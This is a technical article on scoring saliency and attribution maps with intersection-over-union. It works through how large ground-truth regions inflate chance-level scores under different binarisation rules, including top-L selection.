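# Intersection-over-union for scoring saliency maps when the ground-truth region covers most of the input

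## Comparing a saliency map with a marked region

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each element of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. An element may be a pixel or patch in an image, a word in a text, or a time step in a recording. Researchers often test these maps by checking whether the high scores fall inside a region that ought to matter. A common measure of agreement is intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the number of elements in both the highlighted part of the map and the region, divided by the number in at least one of them. IoU is fairly easy to interpret when the region is small, but much harder when the region fills most of the input.

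### Saliency maps and why people score them

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution method's output as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the credit for a single prediction among the features. Some methods compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature. Others cover part of the input and measure how much the model's output changes.

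*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with images, in which a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some X-rays come from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner of each image. Cancer is more common among the centre's patients, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. If it does, a correct saliency map has its high scores on the timestamp.

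The same paper includes a text example built from beer reviews. Each review has a randomly assigned positive or negative label, and every article is changed to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles carry information about the label, so a correct map of an accurate classifier has its high scores on them. Attention weights, which some researchers read as saliency scores, did poorly on this test. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

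(Computer vision has an older use of the word. In the literature that Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Salient Object Detection*, survey, a saliency map predicts what a person will notice in a scene. That is a different question from what a model used.)

Saliency maps are hard to evaluate by eye. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) points out that going through the explanations for a whole dataset one by one is hardly feasible. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, produces cleaner maps than the plain gradient, but Zhou and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a correct map should be smooth. Methods also disagree with one another, and seeing two heatmaps side by side gives a reader no way to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations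 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Where the marked regions come from

Scoring a saliency map requires a ground-truth region, the set of elements that a correct map should highlight. People often draw this region. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image datasets with boxes or outlines, whose subjects include lung nodules, pancreatic tumours, pet breeds, and natural versus urban scenes. For text, *ERASER* (2019) collects datasets in which people have marked the "rationale", the words that support the label. Such regions record what a person considers relevant, which *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats as only a proxy for the evidence a model relies on.

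Synthetic data don't need an annotator to mark the region. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used 10,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, and about 140,000 questions about them. The program behind each question identifies the objects that matter for the answer, and they generated pixel-level masks of those objects. The same approach works for signals. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the voltage of a power network by adding a disturbance to a sine wave, and marked every time step at which the disturbance exceeded a tolerance.

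A compromise between the two is to plant a signal in natural data, as in the beer reviews. For images, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, assigned labels at random so that the birds no longer predicted them, and added an artefact such as a watermark to one class only. A network that predicts these labels well on new photographs must be using the artefact, and in 70% of their runs the network passed 95% accuracy. The marked region is therefore wherever the artefact can appear.

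### IoU, Dice, precision and recall

Let $N$ be the number of elements in the input and $G$ the ground-truth region, with $L = |G|$ elements. Its coverage is $p = L/N$, the share of the input that it fills. Let $S$ be the selected mask, the set of elements that count as highlighted, and $s = |S|/N$ its share of the input. Four scores compare $S$ with $G$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

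$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Precision is the share of the selected mask that lies in the region. Recall is the share of the region that the mask contains. Dice, called F1 in other fields, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Dice and IoU carry the same information about a single input. Write $I$ for the size of the intersection and $T$ for $|S| + |G|$. The union has $T - I$ elements, because the sum counts the shared ones twice, so IoU is $I/(T - I)$ and Dice is $2I/T$. Then

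$$\frac{\text{Dice}}{2 - \text{Dice}} = \frac{2I/T}{2 - 2I/T} = \frac{I}{T - I} = \text{IoU}.$$

IoU and the Dice score rise and fall together, and IoU is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. The exact conversion between them applies to individual inputs but not to averages over a dataset.

The example is a grid of 25 cells with a region of four cells, so $p = 0.16$. In the picture, "b" marks a cell in both the region and the selected mask, "g" a cell in the region only, "s" a cell in the mask only, and a dot a cell in neither.

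```
.  .  .  .  .
.  b  b  .  .
.  g  b  s  .
.  .  .  s  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The selected mask has five cells ($s = 0.20$), three of them in the region. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall 3/4 = 0.75, Dice 6/9 = 0.67 and IoU 3/6 = 0.50. Converting Dice to IoU gives the same value, 0.667/1.333 = 0.50. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), which scores maps of medical images, gives the same formulas in terms of true positives (here 3), false positives (2) and false negatives (1). None of the four scores uses the true negatives, the 19 cells in neither the mask nor the region.

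### A saliency map is not yet a mask

IoU came to this field from object detection and segmentation. A detector outputs a box and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so each prediction is already a set of elements that can be compared directly with the true set. A saliency map instead gives each element a graded score, so computing IoU requires a rule, called the binarisation, for deciding which scores count as important.

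Papers binarise saliency maps in different ways. Zhang and colleagues keep every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) thresholds the map at 0.5, draws the tightest box around the remaining pixels, and counts a success if that box has an IoU above 0.5 with a ground-truth box. Chen and colleagues use top-L binarisation, which keeps the L highest-scoring elements, where L is the number of elements in the marked region.

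The choice matters even on the small grid. Suppose the five selected cells came from one particular threshold on a saliency map. A stricter threshold might keep only two of them, and a looser one might keep ten cells:

| Cells kept | Of these in the region | Precision | Recall | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

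All three rows describe the same map. The first two have equal IoU, although one mask lies entirely inside the region and covers half of it, while the other covers more of the region but also includes elements outside it. A fixed threshold also makes the score depend on how a method distributes its values. Squaring every value in a map that runs from 0 to 1 doesn't change the ranking of the elements, but an element at 0.6 drops to 0.36, below a threshold of 0.5. To avoid choosing a single threshold, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) computes IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

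### When the region covers most of the input

The grid had a coverage of 0.16. Plenty of real test inputs have far more.

Photographers tend to fill the frame with their subject. The best published figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which documents the 1,000-class photograph collection behind much of this research. An object occupies 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, where cats average 46.8%. The 537 ImageNet classes with the smallest objects average 24.1%, so the other 463 average about 49%. These figures are for single objects, but an ImageNet photograph contains 1.61 objects of its class on average, so a region made of all their boxes can be larger. When the organisers built a separate detection task, they removed the classes whose objects averaged more than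 half the image, such as T-shirt, spiderweb and manhole cover. People who test saliency maps on the classification images usually still have those classes in their data.

Boxes add to this, because a box contains background as well as object. Even a circular object fills only 79% of the tightest box around it. The original ImageNet instructions asked for the tightest box, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who re-annotated the 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, draw each box with a moderate margin and put a single box around any group of five or more objects of one class. For a large object, a margin adds a lot of area. A box that spans 80% of the image in each direction covers 64% of it, and adding a margin of 5% of the image's width or height on every side raises that to 81%.

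The correct region can cover much of the image when a classifier relies on the background. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies mainly by the presence of snow. The correct region for that classifier is the snow, and if the animal fills a third of the picture, the snow may fill most of the rest. The correct region can also be large in scene recognition. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), a study of generating images from brain activity, gives a rare direct measurement of coverage. It scores a mask that selects the whole image, and the IoU of that mask equals the coverage because the intersection is $G$ and the union is the whole image. The average was 0.605 for scene regions and between 0.12 and 0.20 for the other three categories (faces, bodies and words).

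Planted signals can be large too. One of the artefacts that Zhou and colleagues used blurs everything outside a central circle. If the radius is a quarter of the image's width, the blur covers 80% of a square image. The marked region $G$ also has to include every place where the artefact could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom, a network can identify the second class by the absence of a watermark at the top, so both strips belong to $G$ in every image.

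The extreme case is a change to the whole image, such as a shift in hue across every pixel. Then $L = N$ and $p = 1$, and a map cannot highlight the wrong pixels because none lie outside the region. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by confining their hue shift to a vertical stripe. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) changed whole images, darkening half of the animal photographs in a dataset and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. With no region to compare against, they split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured the share of importance assigned to lightness.

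Short texts instead reach high coverage because they have few words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses the term "rationale density" for coverage, the ratio of marked words to all words. In a snippet like "a gripping, beautifully acted film", an annotator who marks the three words that express approval has marked 60% of the text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) derives rationales for 9,620 short movie-review snippets from sentiment ratings of each phrase, and marks a phrase when its sentiment is stronger than that of any part of it. Under this rule, a snippet that is more positive as a whole than any phrase inside it is marked in full. Coverage also depends on how annotators' marks are combined, since a region containing every word that any annotator marked is at least as large as one containing only the words they all marked.

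A marked region that covers most of the input can greatly raise published scores. In eight of the 15 fault types that Chen and colleagues simulated, the disturbance covers most of the waveform, and nearly every attribution method they tried reached an IoU of about 0.997. Their baseline averaged 0.65 over all 15 types but 0.26 over the other seven, so the eight types accounted for about four fifths of the overall average. Chen and colleagues noticed this and reported the seven separately. Coverage can also distort a comparison when it is less extreme. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, 16.4% of the area selected by random maps fell inside the heart chamber in adults, compared with 12.4% in children, because a child's chamber takes up less of the image.

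When the ground-truth region covers most of the input, a saliency map can get a high IoU simply because the region is large, even if the map's scores are unrelated to what the model used. Readers then cannot use IoU to tell good maps from bad ones or to compare results on inputs whose regions differ in size.

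## What IoU gives to a mask that carries no information

### The chance level

Suppose someone picks $sN$ of the $N$ elements at random, without looking at the input, the model or the ground-truth region. Each picked element lies in the region with probability $p$, so the intersection has $spN$ elements on average. The mask and the region have $sN + pN$ elements between them, and subtracting the shared ones leaves a union of $(s + p - sp)N$. The chance level, which is the IoU to expect from such a mask, is therefore

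$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{sp}{s + p - sp} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{p} - 1}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $sp$ gives the second form, which shows that the chance level rises when either the mask or the region grows.

| Share selected ($s$) | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
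| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The formula divides the average intersection by the average union, which is slightly different from averaging the IoU. On the earlier 25-cell grid, with a region of four cells and a mask of five, the formula gives 0.098, while the exact average over all possible masks is 0.107. This gap disappears with thousands of independently chosen pixels, but it can stay large when the random mask comes in big connected patches, as masks from real saliency maps often do. For example, if the region fills half the image and the mask is equally likely to be exactly that half or exactly the other half, the average IoU is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.33. The formula is a lower bound on the average IoU as long as every element is equally likely to be selected.

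### The mask that selects everything

The chance level rises with $s$, so the best uninformed mask selects the whole input. Its IoU equals the coverage $p$, so when $p = 0.9$ it scores 0.9 on every input without using a saliency map.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the same result for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Their uninformative classifier gives every example the same score, so the only choice is how many examples to label positive. If a share $b$ of the $n$ examples is truly positive and the classifier labels $c$ examples positive, the expected F1 is $2cb/(bn + c)$. The numerator grows in proportion to $c$ and the denominator grows more slowly, so the best choice is $c = n$, which gives $2b/(1 + b)$. Converting this value from F1 (Dice) to IoU gives exactly $b$, which is the counterpart of coverage.

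Lipton and colleagues were mainly worried about rare labels. When they set thresholds to maximise the average F1 over 26,853 subject terms for biomedical articles, several very rare terms, including "Platypus", were assigned to more than a third of the test articles. With saliency maps, the problem arises when the ground-truth region is large, because the trivial answer already scores close to 1. Lipton and colleagues point out that a high trivial score does little harm on its own, since readers can adjust what they count as a good score, but that it distorts averages. For two images with coverages of 0.1 and 0.9, selecting everything gives a mean IoU of 0.50. A perfect mask on the first image raises the mean to 0.95, whereas a perfect mask on the second raises it only to 0.55. The average over a mixed dataset therefore depends mostly on how well a method does on the small regions.

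### The elements correctly left out

IoU does this because it does not count true negatives. That is convenient at low coverage, where most of an image is background and a score that included it would be high for almost any mask. But when coverage is high, the few background elements are the only evidence of whether a map distinguishes anything.

Suppose the region covers 90 of 100 elements, and the mask from a saliency map leaves out 12 elements, six of which are outside the region. Leaving out 12 at random would exclude only 1.2 of the ten outside elements on average, so the map carries some information about the region. The mask contains 84 elements of the region and four others, so its IoU is 84/94 = 0.894, which is lower than the 0.900 for a mask that selects everything.

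A short calculation gives the general condition. Let a mask leave out a share $r$ of the elements, and let $q$ be the fraction of those that lie outside the region. The intersection is then $p - r(1-q)$ and the union is $1 - rq$, as shares of the input. Their ratio exceeds $p$ only if

$$q > \frac{1}{1 + p}.$$

At a coverage of 0.9, omitting elements from the select-everything mask raises its IoU only if more than 53% of them are background, although only 10% of all elements are background. At a coverage of 0.1, the requirement is 91%, but 90% of all elements are background. A map slightly better than chance can therefore beat the select-everything mask on the small region, but on the large one it must be more than five times better than chance at finding background. Lipton and colleagues prove a more general rule that agrees with this. The mask with the best expected F1 includes an element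 when the odds that the element belongs to the region are at least the mask's IoU.

### Keeping a fixed share of the elements

In practice nobody submits a mask of the whole image, because binarisation usually limits the mask's size. One common rule keeps a fixed percentage of the elements. For example, *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) counts a pixel as salient if its score is above the map's 70th percentile, so every mask covers 30% of the image.

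With $s$ fixed, coverage alone determines the range of possible scores. The best mask either lies entirely inside the region or contains all of it, so the ceiling is the smaller of $s$ and $p$ divided by the larger. The worst mask puts as many elements as it can outside the region. If they don't all fit there, at least $s + p - 1$ must fall inside, and the union is then the whole input. The floor is therefore $s + p - 1$, or zero if that is negative. For a mask of 30%:

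| Coverage | Floor | Chance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The rows for 0.1 and 0.9 have the same ceiling but differ in how far a random map falls below it. On the small region, a perfect map scores four times as high as a random one. On the large region, a perfect map scores only 0.04 more than a random one, and a map that ranks every background element first still gets 0.20. An IoU of 0.29 would therefore be close to the best possible result on the small region but no better than random on the large one.

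The low ceiling also means that a compact, correct map scores poorly on a large region. If a classifier recognises a bus by its front, and a map highlights only the front, all the selected pixels are on the bus. But their IoU with a box around a bus that fills 90% of the picture can't exceed 0.33.

Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, use a fixed percentile so that all masks cover the same number of pixels and the comparison is fair. This reasoning holds for two maps of the same image. With $s$ and $p$ both fixed, IoU depends only on the size of the intersection, so the map with more of its selected pixels in the region always has the higher IoU. They compared networks trained one layer at a time with networks trained all at once, and the layer-by-layer networks had the higher IoU on 74% of 2,000 photographs and 86%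 of 987 chest X-rays. Differences in mask size or coverage can't explain those percentages. Their "localisation accuracy" is harder to interpret because it is the share of images with an IoU above 0.2. If the cut kept 30% of the pixels, a random mask would be expected to exceed 0.2 on any image with coverage above 0.375.

Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023), in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, applied percentile cuts to maps of rat liver tissue. They concluded that IoU was unsuitable for comparing such masks with pathologists' outlines and reported precision instead. Precision doesn't penalise a small mask inside a large region, but it also has a chance level, $p$. Because the mask size was fixed, they expected precision to rise with the outlined area, and it did. Average precision stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 whether they kept many pixels or only the top 5%, and they took this as evidence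 that the overlap didn't come from highlighting enough pixels. But a random mask also has the same expected precision at every cut, which weakens that evidence. They derived a random baseline only for the agreement between two maps of overlapping pieces of tissue. For two random masks that each keep a share $1 - t$, they obtained $(1-t)/(1+t)$, which is the chance formula with $s$ equal to $p$.

### Cutting at a fraction of the maximum

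Another common rule rescales the map so that its highest value is 1 and keeps everything above a fixed fraction. It is standard in weakly supervised object localisation, a neighbouring field in which networks trained only on image labels locate objects. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six papers that all use a threshold of 0.2. Under this rule, a diffuse map gives a larger mask than a map with one sharp peak, and the larger mask has a higher chance level when the ground-truth region is large.

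Results in *SVD-Fusion CAM* illustrate the consequence. The paper compares Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late network layer and weights each by its average gradient, with a method that lets the weights vary across the image and produces a more focused map. IoU is computed on the pixels above half of each map's maximum. The paper also reports "lift", the share of a map's total score that falls inside the region divided by the fraction of the image the region covers, so a uniform map gets 1. On 859 brain scans, where tumours fill a few percent of the image, the focused map scores higher on both measures, with a lift of 2.19 against 1.65 and an IoU of 14.9% against 11.8%. On 1,401 PASCAL photographs, where the boxes fill 44.4% of the image on average, the focused map still has the higher lift, 1.72 against 1.53, but its IoU is 29.0% against Grad-CAM's 37.8%. The paper attributes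 this to a diffuse map overlapping a large box more fully at a fixed threshold.

A mask of the whole image would beat both maps on the photographs, with an average IoU of 44.4%. The ranking by IoU on these photographs could therefore come entirely from mask size. Grad-CAM's maps still have some value, since their lift is well above 1.

When the region is small, by contrast, a heatmap can score low even if it locates the region. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which tests a chest X-ray system on 4,549 cases annotated by radiologists, divides the overlap by the area of the heatmap and gets 0.13 for lung nodules. The paper attributes the low value to the fixed scale of the heatmaps, which inevitably cover much more than a small nodule. The system still located 83% of the nodules by the paper's recall-like measure.

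### Cuts tuned on labelled data

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that any fixed fraction is misleading, because the best cut differs between datasets, networks and methods. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, tends to peak on one distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Later methods spread the map over the body, and at a cut of 0.2 they appear to improve on CAM. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best cut, most of the difference disappeared. Published localisation accuracy on a dataset of birds had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% since CAM. The best of five later methods improved on CAM by an average of only 0.2 percentage points when all were tested under a common protocol on three datasets and three networks.

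Choe and colleagues also found that some earlier papers had chosen their settings by looking at results on the test images. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that this violates the premise of the task, which is that no location labels are available. For most settings, Choe and colleagues propose using a small separate set of labelled images instead. For the threshold, they report the score at the best value, so that a method doesn't lose because its map values are scaled differently.

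Searching for the best threshold doesn't remove the advantage of a large region. If the search includes a threshold low enough to keep everything, the best average IoU can't be lower than the average coverage. If the score is instead the share of images whose box reaches an IoU of 0.5, it can't be lower than the share of images whose region fills at least half the picture. Picking a separate threshold for each image is even more lenient, because every map then gets an IoU of at least $p$ on every image.

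Tuning a threshold on a small sample can miss the select-everything mask by chance. Lipton and colleagues show that, for an uninformative classifier, a threshold high enough to keep only one example has a constant chance of looking better than selecting everything when the sample has fewer than $(1-b)/b^2$ examples. With $b$ as the coverage, this bound is 9,900 elements at 0.01 and 90 at 0.1. At 0.9 it is below one element, so a search will almost always find that an uninformative map does best when the threshold keeps everything.

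Choe and colleagues included a baseline that shows how well a map can score without information about the image or the model. The baseline map is a round blob in the centre of every image, brightest in the middle. The blob's width doesn't affect the score, because the search over thresholds chooses the size of the box.

| Dataset | Centre blob | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (boxes) | 52.5 | 63.5 |
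| Birds (boxes) | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenImages (pixel masks) | 45.8 | 59.1 |

The box scores are the percentage of images with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the OpenImages score is an average precision over pixels. On the birds, two thirds of the later methods' results with randomly chosen settings were worse than the blob's. The blob does well partly because of the objects' size and partly because photographers tend to centre them. The chance formula accounts only for size, so it understates what an uninformed map can score on photographs.

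### Averaging over many cuts

If every single cut is arbitrary, averaging over many seems natural. Serra Aksoy's *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* does this with the area under the IoU curve (AUC-IoU). It compares seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas, using a network that classified 91.75% of its test images correctly. Four of the methods are versions of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank or blurred image to the real one. XRAI sums such scores over image regions, LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs as parts of the image are hidden, and the seventh method is Grad-CAM. The last three columns give the AUC-IoU for small, medium and large lesions.

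| Method | AUC-IoU | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.184 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.115 | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Blur IG | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
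| Guided IG | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Plain IG | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

The ranking changes with the cut. LIME is fourth at 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, while SmoothGrad IG falls from second to fourth. The paper also reports that the choice of cut can shift results by over 200 percentage points, but this figure is less relevant. It refers to the relative gap between a method's AUC-IoU and its IoU at one cut. The gap is largest for plain Integrated Gradients, which ranks last at all three cuts and overall.

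LIME's IoU is 0.157 at every cut, as expected if its maps contain only two values. Its AUC-IoU is 10% lower, at 0.141, because the cuts run only from 0.05 to 0.95, so the area under the curve is 0.157 × 0.9. For the same reason, a perfect two-valued map has an AUC-IoU of 0.9.

Six of the seven methods score higher on large lesions than on small ones. Grad-CAM rises most, from 0.046 to 0.171, and Aksoy reads the differences as evidence of how the methods respond to lesion size. The comparison has no random baseline, but the chance formula can supply one. If a map consists of noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cut at $\tau$ keeps a share $1 - \tau$ of the pixels, and the expected AUC-IoU is

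$$\int_{0.05}^{0.95} \frac{sp}{s + p - sp}\, ds.$$

The small lesions have at most 40,956 pixels and the large ones at least 84,880. On masks of 768 by 768 pixels, the size Aksoy gives, these limits are 6.9% and 14.4% of the image. The noise map's IoU is therefore at most 0.055 on a small lesion and at least 0.105 on a large one, so its average is at least 1.9 times as high on the large lesions. If the small lesions averaged 4% of the image and the large ones 25%, the noise map's average would rise from 0.033 to 0.166, a larger factor than Grad-CAM's.

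So chance could account for all of Grad-CAM's rise, but how much of it is due to chance can't be determined from the published numbers, because that depends on the size of each method's masks. When a mask is much larger than the lesion, its chance level grows almost in proportion to the lesion's area. The chance level of a much smaller mask stays close to $s$, which may be why Blur IG stays flat. On the large lesions, the noise map would score higher than both Blur IG and plain Integrated Gradients because its values are spread evenly, so low thresholds keep most of the image. Those two methods may still be no worse than chance for masks of their own size.

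Averaging over cuts therefore removes the arbitrary choice of a threshold without removing chance. The problem becomes severe at high coverage, as the expected AUC-IoU of three artificial maps shows:

| Map | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, values spread evenly | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking, values spread evenly | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Nearly constant, everything kept at every cut | 0.09 | 0.81 |

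The perfect ranking scores highest by a wide margin when the region is small, but when the region is large it scores only slightly higher than noise and far below a nearly uniform map.

### Boundary errors on large objects

A large object can also get a high IoU for a reason unrelated to chance. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) studied segmentation masks, which trace the outline of an object. When an object grows without changing shape, the number of pixels inside it grows with the square of its width, but the number along its outline grows in proportion to its width. An error of fixed thickness along the outline therefore lowers IoU less for a large object than for a small one.

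If a mask has the right shape and position but is five pixels too small on every side, its IoU depends on the size of the object. For a square object 50 pixels wide, the mask is 40 pixels wide and the IoU is $40^2/50^2 = 0.64$. For one 200 pixels wide, the IoU is $190^2/200^2 = 0.90$. Cheng and colleagues give a real example in which people outlined a fridge and a wing twice each. The wing had less than a hundredth of the fridge's area. The two outlines differed by a similar distance for both objects, but the IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. Boundary IoU, their alternative, compares only the parts of the two masks that lie within a set distance of their outlines. It gave 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

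The chance level depends on the share of the input that the region fills, while how much a boundary error lowers the score depends on the region's width relative to the thickness of the error. In an image 224 pixels wide, the 200-pixel square has a coverage of 0.80, and a random mask of half the image has an expected score of 0.44. In an image 2,000 pixels wide, the same square has a coverage of 0.01, and the expected score falls to about 0.01. A mask five pixels too small on every side scores 0.90 in both images.

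## Keeping the top L elements, with L equal to the region's size

Top-L binarisation keeps exactly as many elements of the saliency map as the ground-truth region contains, so every method gets a mask of the right size. A threshold can give one method a larger mask than another, and a fixed percentage often gives every method a mask of the wrong size. With top-L binarisation, however, a random map's score still rises with coverage, and once the region fills more than half the input, even the worst map scores above zero.

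### The procedure

Scoring one map takes five steps:

1. Reduce the map to one number per element, for example by adding up the three colour channels of each pixel.
2. Count the elements in the ground-truth region. This count is $L$.
3. Sort all $N$ elements from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Keep the first $L$ as the selected mask.
5. Count the hits $H$, which are the kept elements that lie in the region, and compute IoU as $H/(2L - H)$.

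The mask and the region have $L$ elements each and share $H$ of them, so the denominator, the size of their union, is $2L - H$. On the 25-cell grid from earlier, the region has four cells, so the rule keeps the four highest-scoring cells. If three of them lie in the region, the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60.

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) adopted this rule to compare attribution methods fairly by IoU on chest X-rays. Experts had marked the ground-truth regions by drawing boxes or outlines around six kinds of finding, including masses and enlarged hearts. An enlarged heart takes up far more of an X-ray than most masses do, so keeping the same percentage of pixels for every image would not suit both. *Extremal Contours* (2025) also applies this rule, to 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and reports the share of the kept pixels that fall inside the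 annotation.

Top-L binarisation needs no threshold, only the size of each image's region, which anyone computing IoU already has. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), by contrast, has to choose an IoU threshold on a separate set of images before scoring. Top-L binarisation also uses only the order of the scores, so squaring every score in a map with values from 0 to 1 doesn't change which elements it keeps.

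All methods get masks of the same size on a given image, so none can score higher just by producing larger masks, which could entirely explain Grad-CAM's higher IoU on the PASCAL photographs. A method can also get a perfect score at any coverage if it ranks every element in the region above every element outside it. With a fixed cut of 30%, the best possible IoU on a region that fills 90% of the image was 0.33.

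The drawback is that the score doesn't test whether a map shows how far the important area extends, because the mask's size comes from the ground truth. A map that fades out gradually and one that stops sharply at the region's edge can get the same IoU.

### Four scores become one

Let $h = H/L$ be the hit rate, the share of the top $L$ elements that lie in the region. The mask and the region now have the same size, $L$, so

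$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} = \frac{H}{L} = h, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2H}{L + L} = h, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{H}{2L - H} = \frac{h}{2 - h}.$$

Reporting all four scores for a single image therefore repeats the same information, since three of them equal $h$ and IoU can be computed from $h$. A hit rate of 0.8 gives an IoU of 0.67, and 0.5 gives 0.33. The inverse is $h = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$.

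Average IoU and average hit rate over several images can still rank methods differently, because the curve $h/(2-h)$ bends upwards. Suppose one method has hit rates of 1.0 and 0.5 on two images, and another has 0.75 on both. Their average hit rates are equal, but the first method has an average IoU of 0.67 and the second 0.60. Average IoU therefore favours a method that does very well on some images and badly on others.

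### Chance and the floor

A random map puts each element of the region in its top $L$ with probability $L/N = p$. Its expected hit rate is therefore exactly $p$, and putting that into the formula for IoU gives

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

This is the general chance formula with the mask's share $s$ equal to $p$, and the true average is again slightly higher.

Two published derivations agree with it. Bertolini and colleagues' formula for random masks, $(1-t)/(1+t)$, becomes $p/(2-p)$ when $p = 1 - t$. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) describes a method that estimates a neural network's uncertainty by switching off different parts of the network with random masks. The overlap between the masks affects the estimate, so the paper approximates their average IoU. If each mask keeps one element in $k$, the approximation is $1/(2k-1)$, which is $p/(2-p)$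 with $p = 1/k$. It closely matched the IoU of the masks that the method generated over a wide range of $k$.

The floor comes from a shortage of wrong answers. A map has to place $L$ elements in its mask, but only $N - L$ elements lie outside the region. When $L$ is larger than $N - L$, at least $2L - N$ of the kept elements must be hits. In that worst case the mask and the region together cover the whole input, so the union is $N$ and

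$$\text{IoU}_{\text{floor}} = \frac{2L - N}{N} = 2p - 1 \qquad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At lower coverage the floor is zero. The last column of the table gives the distance between a random map and a perfect one.

| Coverage ($p$) | Floor | Chance | Perfect minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
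| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Many papers count an IoU of 0.5 as a success. Under top-L binarisation, an IoU of 0.5 requires a hit rate of two thirds. A random map reaches this hit rate on average when the region covers two thirds of the input. When the region covers at least three quarters, every map reaches it, including one that ranks all the background first.

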